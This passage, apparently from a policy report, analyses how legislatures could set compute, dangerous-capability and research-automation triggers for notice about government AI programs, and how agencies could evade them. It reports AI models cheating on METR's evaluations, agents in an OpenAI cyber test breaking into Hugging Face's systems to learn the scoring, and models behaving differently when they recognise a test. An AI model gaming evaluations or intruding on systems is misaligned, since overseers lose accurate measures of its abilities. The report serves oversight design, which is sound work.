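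This measures average error over all kinds of text, and a model can get much better at one task while the average barely changes. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a finding that fine-tuning with 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute can drastically improve performance on particular tasks. An agency could train a model to break into networks while staying far below 15 percent.

They also wanted a cut-off because regulators cannot follow every small change to a model. In late 2024 Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama alone. Heim and Koessler go further and would count only pre-training, partly because later training was much smaller. Neither reason is strong for a state program, because an agency has few models and its own logs, and the reinforcement learning in the example above added 22 percent. A state clause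 should count all later training, though a model given a small amount of fine-tuning can still fall below the threshold.

Developers can also use an old model to help train a new one. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the output of a larger "teacher". Kickstarting is similar but lets the student surpass its teacher, and "reincarnation" reuses an earlier system to shorten reinforcement learning. Pistillo and Villalobos assume that these methods can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. That looks high as a general figure, because it rests partly on students a tenth of the teacher's size, which do not necessarily perform as well, and partly on reinforcement-learning experiments outside language. The direct comparison of language models they present shows a 60 percent saving, or a factor of 2.5.

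Even the smaller saving in compute matters when the teacher is a commercial product. An agency could use a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations to generate training data for its own student model. If it trained the student with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, its count would be only a fifth of the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest either covering every student whose teacher exceeds the threshold or lowering the threshold tenfold for students. Covering every such student is the better rule because it depends on how the agency trained the model, not on an estimate of the compute saved.

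The U.S. House of Representatives bill already has suitable wording, though it applies only to emergency orders. An order against one model also covers later models "trained, in substantial part, on the outputs, weights [parameters], or internal representations" of that model. People will dispute what counts as a substantial part, but without that qualifier the rule could cover almost any model trained on recent web pages, since many of those pages contain AI-generated text.

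In model expansion, developers add untrained parameters to a trained model and then train the larger version, which learns faster because part of it already works. Pistillo and Villalobos report that this saves between 20 and 76 percent of training compute. At 76 percent, a capability that would take 10²⁶ operations from scratch takes 2.4 × 10²⁵. A cumulative count includes the training of both the small model and the enlarged one, but not the operations saved. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore propose a threshold of 5 × 10²⁵, or even 2 × 10²⁵, for expanded models. Many of the experiments behind these figures used small, old language models such as BERT and GPT-2, so the savings for a frontier model could be quite different. A lower threshold for every model would be simpler than a special one for expanded models, which would require the auditor to reconstruct a model's history.

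The last technique is to spend more computation after training, on inference, which is the running of the trained model. For instance, a program can have the model try a problem a thousand times and keep the best answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much inference per request can make up for about 100 times less training. On their figures, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations normally uses about 10¹¹ per request. If it used 10¹⁴ instead, it could perform roughly like a model trained with 10²⁶. For most tasks the benefit levels off at about that point, but in mathematics and coding a further large increase in inference can make up for up to 1,000 to 10,000 times less training.

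Extra inference makes every request more expensive, which may deter a company with millions of users but is less likely to deter an intelligence agency with a single valuable target. Breaking into a network is also largely a coding task, and coding is where extra inference helps most. One proposed remedy is to convert the extra inference into equivalent training compute and add it to the total. This would be very hard to apply in a notice clause because operators can change the amount of inference for every request, so the same model could be above the threshold in the morning and below it in the afternoon. Requiring notice before a model gets access to sensitive data or networks would cover heavy use more reliably.

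### Who counts the original compute

If most government models begin as commercial ones, the drafter has to decide whether the company's compute counts. Suppose an agency buys a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and uses another 2 × 10²⁵ to train it for network intrusion. The model passes the threshold of 10²⁶ if the company's compute counts, but not if only the agency's does.

| Counting rule | What the auditor compares | Notice? |
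|---|---|---|
| Count only what the agency and its contractors did | 2 × 10²⁵ against 10²⁶ | No |
| Count the original run and all later training, as in the FRONTIER Act | 2.2 × 10²⁶ against 10²⁶ | Yes, as for any adjustment, however small |
| Treat the model as new if the added training exceeds a third of the original, as in the EU | 2 × 10²⁵ against 6.7 × 10²⁵ | No |

The European rule comes from the Commission's guidelines. The one-third test applies only to a company that modifies someone else's model, according to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). Anything the original developer does later counts as part of the same model. A company that meets the test takes on duties only for its modification.

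This is a sensible way to divide responsibility between two companies, because the original developer remains responsible for the model if the second company does too little to become a provider. But under a notice clause, the commercial developer would have no duty to notify the legislature, so if the agency stayed below one third, no one would have to.

The guidelines are more helpful on missing information. Developers often keep their compute figures secret, so a buyer may not know what a third of the original would be. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a modifier that cannot find or estimate the figure must use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, for a model with systemic risk. The agency in the example would exceed that six times over. A modifier that doesn't know the figure therefore faces a stricter test, which gives it a good reason to ask. A state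 clause could go further and presume that a commercial model is above the threshold unless the supplier provides a figure.

The best rule for state programs is to count every operation, whoever performed it. The FRONTIER Act's wording probably means this, but it does not say who must have carried out the original run, so a drafter should add "by any person". To avoid the many notices this would otherwise cause, the agency could send one when a program adopts a base model above the threshold, another when the program's own added training passes 10²⁴ operations, and one more at each tenfold increase after that. In the example, the committees would receive notices at adoption, at 10²⁴ and at 10²⁵. The last two would show that the agency was doing much more than adjusting the model's tone.

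### How a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 each year. The estimate is several years old and the present rate is uncertain, so the table also shows what would happen if the yearly factor were three or six.

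| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after one year for what once took 10²⁶ | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

If training efficiency improves sixfold each year, a program could match a 10²⁶-operation model two years later with less than 3 percent of the compute. Capability can even rise while compute falls. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, found that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released a few months earlier. A threshold between the two totals would have missed GPT-5, the more capable model, while covering GPT-4.5.

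At the same time, training budgets are growing, so a fixed threshold also catches a growing number of unexceptional models. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, no known model had passed 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2024. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) put the number of publicly available models above that threshold at two in April 2025 and forecast 45 to 148 by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. For 10²⁵, they forecast 103 to 306. Both ranges are 90 percent intervals.

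The forecast assumes that the total compute available for AI will grow about fourfold a year and that 30 to 40 percent of it will go to training models for release. It then divides that amount among models of different sizes in the proportions seen between 2017 and 2023. The data cover only notable models, which pushes the estimates down, and would not include secret government models. The forecast is still relevant to drafters because agencies will be buying from this market. By 2028, a committee may learn almost nothing from being told that a program uses a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

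Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. The number of models covered stays much steadier, at a median of 14 to 16 a year through 2028. This kind of threshold is attractive for commercial models that agencies adopt, because it would pick out the few near the frontier.

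A moving threshold is a poor fit for models that the government trains. Applying it requires knowing the size of the largest training run, which companies and foreign governments may not disclose. The threshold also rises with the frontier, even if the models below it are no safer. If a company trained a model with 10²⁸ operations, the threshold would rise to 10²⁷, and an agency could train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ without notifying the legislature. Efficiency gains call for a threshold that falls over time. The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness, since officials could raise its threshold but not lower it.

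Some researchers propose using "effective compute" instead, which adjusts for better algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation. A law might refer to 10²⁵ operations at 2023 algorithmic efficiency. But Pistillo and colleagues note that there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute. Two honest auditors could get different answers, which would remove the main advantage of counting operations.

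A simpler course is to set a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ for models that an agency trains or commissions, ten times lower than the American figure. That margin would last about two and a half years at a gain of 2.5 times a year, but only about 15 months at six times a year. Heim and Koessler suggest a buffer of similar size to allow for future improvements in fine-tuning and other post-training methods. For companies, such a low threshold could bring hundreds of models under regulation. Far fewer government programs are likely to train models on this scale, and the committees can tolerate some false alarms.

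### Compute against the three tests

Training compute is probably the most objective trigger available, as long as the clause specifies what to include, which method to use and whose operations count. Two auditors with the same logs should then agree to within the error in their estimates of utilization, leaving only runs close to the threshold in doubt. The rule for models distilled from larger ones is less exact, because it depends on what counts as a substantial part of the training.

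How easily an agency can manipulate a compute trigger depends on the kind of program. Training a frontier model from scratch takes an enormous number of operations and leaves purchase records, power bills and job logs, but an agency can add a dangerous skill to a commercial model with very little compute. If the clause counts the original run, the committees will know that the agency has a large model, but not what the model has learned to do.

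A compute trigger gives legislatures earlier notice than any test of a finished model could, provided that the duty to notify begins when the agency plans the training run. A committee can then get a month's warning of a run that lasts 12 days. However, the trigger doesn't cover new capabilities in a model the agency already owns, which someone has to find by testing the model.

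## Dangerous-capability evaluations as the trigger

A test can reveal a new skill in a model whose training compute has barely changed. One kind of test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the CyBench benchmark measures how well an AI agent (a model that works through a task using software tools) can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems on its own. Another kind is a cyber range, a mock computer network in which the agent must carry out a whole attack step by step. Evaluators can't ask a model to make a biological weapon, so they use stand-ins such as questions about laboratory problems, or they compare how people perform with and without the model's help. Raman and colleagues recommend comparing against a suitable base case when judging whether a model adds a minimal or a substantial risk.

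Each method produces a score, but the same model can score very differently under different test conditions. A notice clause therefore has to specify those conditions as well as the score that triggers notice.

### What the clause must fix

| Detail | What can go wrong if the clause leaves it open | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | The agency picks tasks that the model fails | A named version of a test, in an annex that may be classified |
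| Model checkpoint | The agency tests an old or weaker copy | The most capable checkpoint saved so far, and every version in use |
| Safeguards | The model refuses the tasks and scores zero | Safeguards off |
| Elicitation (the effort spent to bring out the model's best performance) | Staff give the model few tools or little time | At least the tools, running time and computing power that the program gives the model in other work |
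| Number of runs | One unlucky run decides the result | At least 10 |
| Pass rate | Lawyers argue about whether a model that succeeds occasionally "can" do the task | Two successes in 10 runs |
| Cheating | Evaluators score rule-breaking in different ways | Score it both as failure and as success, and use the higher result |
| Frequency | The agency tests once, early in training | Every 30 days during training, at the end of each training run, and before first use |

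The rule on safeguards matters more for a government than for a company's customers. METR (2026) reported that OpenAI supplied both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol for METR's evaluation. An agency may well run something closer to the railfree version. The Pentagon has been in a legal dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits on certain military uses of its models, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). A score from the public version of a model could therefore be a poor guide to the version an agency uses.

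Defense One also notes that government "access" to a model can mean several things. An agency might run a copy on government computers, which lets it keep the same version and switch off the safeguards itself. Or it might use the model through a service that the company controls. It then needs the company's help to do either, and the company may update the model without the agency noticing. The contract should require the company to identify each version and to provide one without safeguards for testing.

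Elicitation is harder to specify, because evaluators can always try another prompt or allow more time. Suppose a model completes an attack in 10 percent of its attempts. A single test run would probably fail, but if the attempts are independent, ten of them give a 65 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and 50 give a chance of more than 99 percent. An agency that can easily retry needs only one success. Real attacks would succeed less often than this calculation suggests, since a failed attempt may alert the defenders and a model may keep failing for the same reason. Still, a clause that lets the agency test with one attempt and operate with 50 would not measure what the model can do in operation. If the clause instead ties the test to the resources the program already gives the model in its other work, drafters don't have to predict the best elicitation method, and an auditor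 can check the test against the job logs.

### The benchmark in Executive Order 14409

The main American example of a government-set capability threshold is in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that designation. The text in the Federal Register does not say which capabilities count. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) gives the discovery or exploitation of software vulnerabilities at scale as examples, and explains that publishing the benchmark could help adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect.

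The public text specifies none of the eight details in the table. The classified process may cover them all, but a committee that has not seen the process cannot tell whether an agency has followed it.

The order is written for private developers. A company may ask the government whether a model under development meets the designation, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order expressly rules out a licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the arrangement is voluntary in name only, because the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models ten days after the President signed the order. Whether or not the arrangement is voluntary for companies, the order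 would not require an agency to do anything if the agency trained a model that passed the threshold.

The order also does not require anyone to notify Congress. Hickok observes that it does not require even an unclassified summary and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. This gap already affects a program that a legislature would probably want to hear about. Defense One cites reports that the NSA is using versions of Mythos, an Anthropic model, on an experimental basis. Anthropic withheld the first version from public release because it was so good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. The NSA is reportedly using the model to test the defences of American military networks, and to see how well it can find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

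The threshold was due by 1 August 2026. On 3 August a White House official said that the voluntary framework for companies was complete (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The official did not disclose the threshold. It is classified, and the government shares it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The framework is unclassified but still secret (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026).

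Officials went through the framework with company staff the next day, and a few more details emerged. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source and has state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". Axios reported in September that the White House did not let people at the meeting scan or photograph the document. If these accounts are right, the framework itself has no usable capability threshold, and any precise threshold exists only in the classified process.

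The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). It is also unclear how much testing has taken place under it. The NSA's deputy director said in late August that the agency wanted access to all models, but Defense One noted that his remarks did not show the program for testing unreleased models was fully operational. Several senators wrote to the administration to ask about the framework, which suggests they had no other reliable way to learn what it contained.

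The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of coverage gaps if developers decline to take part, if the criteria are narrow or if the review is too short. A statute on state programs could remove the first gap by making the test compulsory for the government's own models. It could also use the existing benchmark, which would spare each agency from building another:

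> If a model in a covered program meets the cyber threshold set under section 3(a) of Executive Order 14409, as it stood on the date of this Act, or any lower threshold set later, the agency head shall notify the committees within seven days. The Director of the NSA shall give the committees the threshold, the test procedure and any change to either within the same period.

The words "as it stood" keep the duty in force if a later president rescinds the order, and prevent officials from raising the threshold in secret. The clause uses the cyber threshold but not the term "covered frontier model", because the reported definition excludes open models. An agency could download an open model and fine-tune it to attack networks, and the model would still fall outside that definition.

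### How many runs and how many successes

Even a well-specified test gives an uncertain result when evaluators run it only a few times. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack. The model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later checkpoint finished it in 6 of 10.

Each result is an estimate, based on a small sample, of the model's true success rate, which is the share of attempts the model would complete if the institute could repeat the test indefinitely. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for that rate runs from about 7 to 65 percent. For 6 in 10, it runs from about 26 to 88 percent. These intervals overlap so much that the later checkpoint may have been no better. If two equally good checkpoints completed nine of 20 attempts between them, the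 later one would account for at least six of the nine about 18 percent of the time by chance.

Now suppose a clause requires notice if a model succeeds in at least 5 of 10 runs. The rule misses a model whenever it succeeds four times or fewer. For a model with a true rate of 50 percent, all 1,024 possible sequences of success and failure are equally likely, and the chance of a miss is

(1 + 10 + 45 + 120 + 210) / 1,024 = 386 / 1,024 ≈ 38 percent.

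The numbers in the bracket count the sequences with zero, one, two, three and four successes. The table gives each rule's chance of producing a notice.

| Rule | True rate 10% | True rate 30% | True rate 50% | True rate 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5 of 10 | 0.2% | 15% | 62% | 95% |
| At least 3 of 10 | 7% | 62% | 95% | 99.8% |
| At least 1 of 10 | 65% | 97% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| At least 40 of 100 | Almost 0% | 2% | 98% | Almost 100% |

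More runs separate weak models from strong ones much better, as the last row shows, but they help little when a model's true success rate is exactly the required rate. A rule requiring at least 50 successes in 100 runs would still miss a model with a true rate of 50 percent about 46 percent of the time. The drafter therefore has to set the required rate below the rate that worries the legislature. Raman and colleagues make the same point more generally, recommending margins of safety to allow for uncertainty.

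An agency's lawyers may prefer a rule that requires proof, at the usual 95 percent level, that a model has crossed the 50 percent threshold. With ten runs, the confidence interval lies entirely above 50 percent only if the model succeeds at least nine times, so the legislature would not be notified about a model with a true success rate of 70 percent about 85 percent of the time. The drafter can instead reverse the burden of proof and require notice unless the interval lies entirely below 50 percent. That happens only with zero or one success, so two successes trigger notice, and a model with a true rate of 50 percent would go unreported only about 1 percent of the time. This is the better rule because a needless notice does little harm. The clause can state "two successes in 10 runs" without mentioning confidence intervals.

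The same arithmetic is a problem when the annex contains many tasks. Suppose there are ten, and a model's true success rate is 5 percent on each. The chance of two successes on a given task is about 9 percent, but the chance of two successes on at least one of the ten is about 59 percent. A clause that any single task can trigger should list only a few tasks, each a complete attack, or be changed to require two successes on each of several tasks.

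Repeating the test also makes a lasting miss less likely and a false alarm more likely. Under the rule of 5 in 10, a model with a true rate of 50 percent has a 14 percent chance of not triggering the rule in two monthly tests in a row, and about a 5 percent chance in three. Each miss delays notice to the legislature by a month. A model with a true rate of 30 percent has about a 62 percent chance of setting off a false alarm at least once in six tests.

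In a long test, evaluators can record how many of the 32 steps the model completes, even if it doesn't finish. A rule requiring a preliminary notice when a model first completes 24 steps would give the committees some warning before it completes an attack.

### When the model cheats

Models sometimes pass a test by breaking its rules or exploiting a loophole in the scoring, and evaluators have to decide how to count this. That decision greatly affected GPT-5.6 Sol's score in METR's evaluation. METR estimates a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is measured in human working time, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). A horizon of ten hours means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person ten hours, however long the model itself takes. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t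 measure it* reports that the test uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. R&D World reports the three estimates that followed. The last column adds a hypothetical clause that requires notice at 40 hours, a normal working week.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | Notice at 40 hours? |
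|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | No |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | Yes |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Yes |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Leaving out the cheating also removed the data for several of the longest tasks, so the confidence interval around 71 hours ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. Estimates would be uncertain even without the cheating. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, so two honest evaluators could disagree about whether that model had crossed a three-hour threshold.

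A time horizon is therefore a poor trigger, though it would be useful in a notice. The number of successes on a named set of tasks is easier to apply because anyone can check it in the test records, while a time horizon is an estimate from a statistical model.

In a test of hacking, cheating can itself be evidence of the capability. A model that breaks into the computer that scores the test has failed the assigned task but shown that it can hack. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that their main motive seemed to be to learn how the scoring worked. If a clause counted this only as a failed run, the legislature would get no notice of a real intrusion. The drafter should require evaluators to calculate the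 result twice, counting cheating as failure and then as success, and to use the higher figure and describe the cheating in the notice. The drafter should also require notice when a result is inconclusive, as it was in August when OpenAI said it could not rule out a critical level of cyber capability in its Astra model.

### Tests wear out

A fixed test stops being useful when most new models pass it. The fastest recent example is Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of extremely hard mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of the problems. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to distinguish the best models.

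The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) replaced the original 50 Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43, after a review that addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. The improvement is still very large. But a law that named "FrontierMath Tier 4" without a version would have become ambiguous in June 2026, and an agency could have argued for using whichever set gave its model the lower score.

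Coding tests have had similar faults. SWE-bench Verified measures whether models can fix real software problems. OpenAI audited 138 of its 500 tasks, choosing ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 percent of those had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 tasks, or one in six of the full set. If a notice clause had required a score of 90 percent on this benchmark, a model that solved every task correctly might never have triggered it. The audit also found that models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises scores, so the net effect on any one model's score is hard to work out.

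Cyber tests are also becoming too easy for frontier models. The Frontier Model Forum reports that Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, and that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved a complex cyber range built by the UK institute. An agency that adopted Mythos under a CyBench trigger would send the committees one notice. If it later switched to a model several times as capable, the score could not rise further, so the trigger would not require a second notice.

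A drafter can require a harder test before the old one becomes useless. For example, once any model, public or secret, completes 80 percent of the tasks, the evaluators could have 90 days to add a harder set. This would create a new level, and a model that reached it would require a new notice. The old test should stay in force, because evaluators who could replace it might choose tasks hard enough to postpone the next crossing. Keeping some of the tasks secret also helps, because developers cannot train on the answers.

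To guard against faults in the tasks themselves, the clause can set the level by comparison with a reference model, such as a named version of a commercial system, and require notice when a program's model does at least as well on the same tasks. A broken task then lowers both models' scores, though not always equally. The government would need to keep a working copy of the reference model because companies withdraw old versions.

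### How a program could avoid a crossing

A program can avoid notifying the legislature by testing late. The framework Axios described encourages companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This makes sense for deciding whether a product is safe to release, but it would be a bad rule for a government model, which staff may use internally for months without any release. The 30-day testing schedule addresses this for long training runs, but a 12-day run could begin and end between two tests, so the table also requires a test at the end of each run. If a model is fine-tuned several times a month, the clause could allow a shorter automatic test each time and require the full test only if the score rises.

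The program can also underestimate a model's abilities by limiting its tools, time or number of attempts in tests. This can happen without dishonesty, since staff who are busy or have no reason to want a high score may stop after the first reasonable setup. An auditor can compare the test logs with logs of the model's other work, and a large difference in running time would be easy to see. The auditor can also run the same setup on a commercial model whose abilities other evaluators have already measured. If that model scores far below its published result, the setup is too weak. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so evaluators should compare low scores with records of the model's real work.

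A program might submit a weaker checkpoint for testing, such as January's copy in April, or a general version without the fine-tuning that taught it to attack networks. The remedy is to require the program to keep a list of every checkpoint it saves, with a cryptographic hash for each. The hash is a short code calculated from the model's parameters, and it changes if anyone alters them. The evaluator then chooses from the list and can confirm that the tested copy matches the one in use. If the program normally combines several models, such as one that finds weaknesses and another that writes the code to exploit them, the evaluator should test the combination.

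The results also need to reach the legislature unaltered. METR noted that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, because the company had shared sensitive information. An agency could claim the same power over an evaluator's findings unless the statute denies it. The clause could combine these answers:

> The evaluator shall choose the checkpoint from a complete list kept by the program. The evaluator shall test it with safeguards disabled and with at least the tools, running time and computing power that the program has given any version of the model in the past 90 days. No one in the program may change the evaluator's findings. If the program misses a test, or the evaluator cannot reach a result, the agency head shall notify the committees as if the model had crossed the threshold.

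The last sentence is probably the most important, because without it an agency gains by delaying a test or making it fail. That sentence will produce some needless notices, for example when a facility loses power during a scheduled test, but a committee can deal with those in a few minutes.

### How far a legislature can rely on the results

An evaluation trigger can be nearly as objective as a compute trigger if the clause fixes all eight details. Repeating the test may give a different count, so the statute should base the trigger on the recorded number of successes, whatever the model's true success rate. Two auditors with the same records should then agree on whether the trigger was met, except perhaps when they must decide whether an unusual solution was cheating. If the statute instead used a phrase such as "advanced cyber capabilities" without a task set and a number, they would have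 almost no basis for agreement.

The main weakness of dangerous-capability evaluations is that a program can easily manipulate them to get a low score for a capable model. It would struggle to get a high score for a model that lacks the skill, unless the model had already seen the answers. Committees can therefore treat a high score as strong evidence that a model has the capability, but a low score as only weak evidence that it doesn't. A low score should never excuse an agency from a notice that another trigger requires.

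Notices based on evaluations also arrive later than notices based on training plans. If tests start every 30 days and each takes five days to run, with five more for a finding and seven for the notice, the committees might not hear about a new capability until 47 days after it appears. Requiring a test before first operational use limits the harm from this delay, because the program cannot lawfully use the model in operations until someone has tested it.

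## AI research automation as the trigger

A delay of 47 days does little harm if a program needs six months to reach its next serious capability. It does much more harm if the program is speeding up its own development by using AI to choose ideas, write code, run experiments and analyse the results. If automation made a program four times as fast, six months of progress would take about 46 days, and the program could reach a second threshold before the committees heard about the first.

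A legislature might therefore care more about research automation than about any single dangerous skill. A test of network intrusion measures only that skill, while evidence that a program has begun to speed up its own research is relevant to every threshold in the statute and to dangerous skills for which nobody has written a test.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The best evidence on AI research automation comes from a company, Anthropic. After 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto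 freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed about 80 percent of it to the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers.

A doubling of speed does not have to lead to further doublings. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, modelled the feedback loop in which better AI improves research and better research improves AI. The strength of the loop is the product of three quantities:

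return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability

Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 percent change in another. If their product is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed number of researchers and chips. If it is below 1, progress slows unless the developer keeps adding researchers and chips.

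Using rough public data, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that the product would pass 1 if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimated that the actual gain per point has been about 9 percent since coding agents came into use. They concluded that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be getting stronger. A shortage of chips could weaken the loops, because AI agents may produce more ideas than a developer has the chips to test.

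The 9 percent figure relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what laboratories spend on running AI researchers. The figure also dates from September, before METR published results that included Anthropic's unreleased models. It is still a good reason to doubt that runaway acceleration has begun. But the case for a notice clause doesn't depend on this dispute, because a program that doubles its speed for a year and then levels off has still made two years of progress in one. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, so a drafter who waits for proof will probably get it too late.

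### Four things a clause could measure

Research automation has four measurable aspects: how well AI performs on research tasks, how much of the research it does, how much faster progress becomes, and how much human review is lost. A program can score high on some of these and low on others.

Evaluators can measure performance on research tasks directly. One benchmark, CORE-Bench, tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark 15 months later. The company adds that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, because that depends on how researchers use it.

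The share of work that AI does can rise a long way before development gets much faster, because the remaining human work sets the pace. If AI does a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast as people did, and the rest takes as long as before, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computer engineering, the parts of a process that do not speed up limit how much faster the whole can get. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model let them work up to 12 times as fast, which METR considered very weak evidence. Even if 55 percent of the company's work became 12 times as fast, Anthropic as a whole would only double its speed if the rest did not change.

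As AI takes over more of the research work, the last few percentage points speed up progress far more than the first few. If AI does its share almost instantly, raising that share from 5 to 10 percent increases the speed-up from 1.05 to 1.11 times, while raising it from 90 to 95 percent increases it from 10 to 20 times. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that automating the last task that still needs people could greatly accelerate progress while barely changing the measured share.

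A committee would most want to know how much AI has sped up the program. This is also the hardest of the four to establish, since someone has to estimate how fast the program would have moved without AI.

Losing human review matters because people may approve work they no longer understand. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. A developer under pressure can remove that bottleneck by reviewing less. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a monitoring system at Anthropic that flags roughly 100,000 records of AI agents' work each week for more automated review and passes about 50 of them to people. Those 50 may be enough if the automated review is reliable, but people see very little of the work themselves.

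### Fourteen metrics and who holds the data

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for research automation and its effects. They describe tests of research ability as leading indicators and many of the other metrics as lagging ones. The last column of the table shows whether each of the 14 leads or lags. For the metrics about oversight, "leads" means that the metric can reveal a weakness before that weakness causes an incident.

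| Metric | Who holds the data | Leads or lags |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI performance on research tasks | Developer, and outside evaluators with access to the model | Leads |
| 2. Performance of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | Whoever runs the trial | Leads |
| 3. Whether monitoring catches an AI told to sabotage research | Developer | Leads |
| 4. Tests for deception, sabotage and similar behaviour | Developer and outside evaluators | Leads |
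| 5. Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Developer; outsiders can estimate it | Lags |
| 6. Staff estimates of their own productivity gains | Developer | Lags, apart from questions about the coming months |
| 7. Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Developer | Lags slightly if staff record it at each decision |
| 8. How researchers spend their time | Developer | Lags |
| 9. Defects in AI-generated work | Developer | Lags |
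| 10. Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Developer | Lags |
| 11. Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Developer; outsiders can estimate headcount | Lags |
| 12. How the developer divides its compute | Developer; outsiders can make rough estimates | Lags, unless taken from plans |
| 13. Compute as a share of research spending | Developer | Lags |
| 14. Actions that AI systems may take without human approval | Developer | Leads |

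The developer holds most of the data and, as Chan and colleagues point out, might understate automation for fear of government intervention. They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting of metrics 7, 10, 12 and 13. For a state program, the agency would have to collect these figures and pass them on.

Several of the metrics are also ambiguous. Suppose a program spends $12 million on researchers and $28 million on compute, so compute makes up 70 percent of its research spending. Spending another $20 million on a large training run would raise that share to 80 percent, even if people still did all the research. This makes metric 13 useful in a notice but a poor trigger. Headcount is also a poor trigger, because a program may hire more people while AI takes over much of the work.

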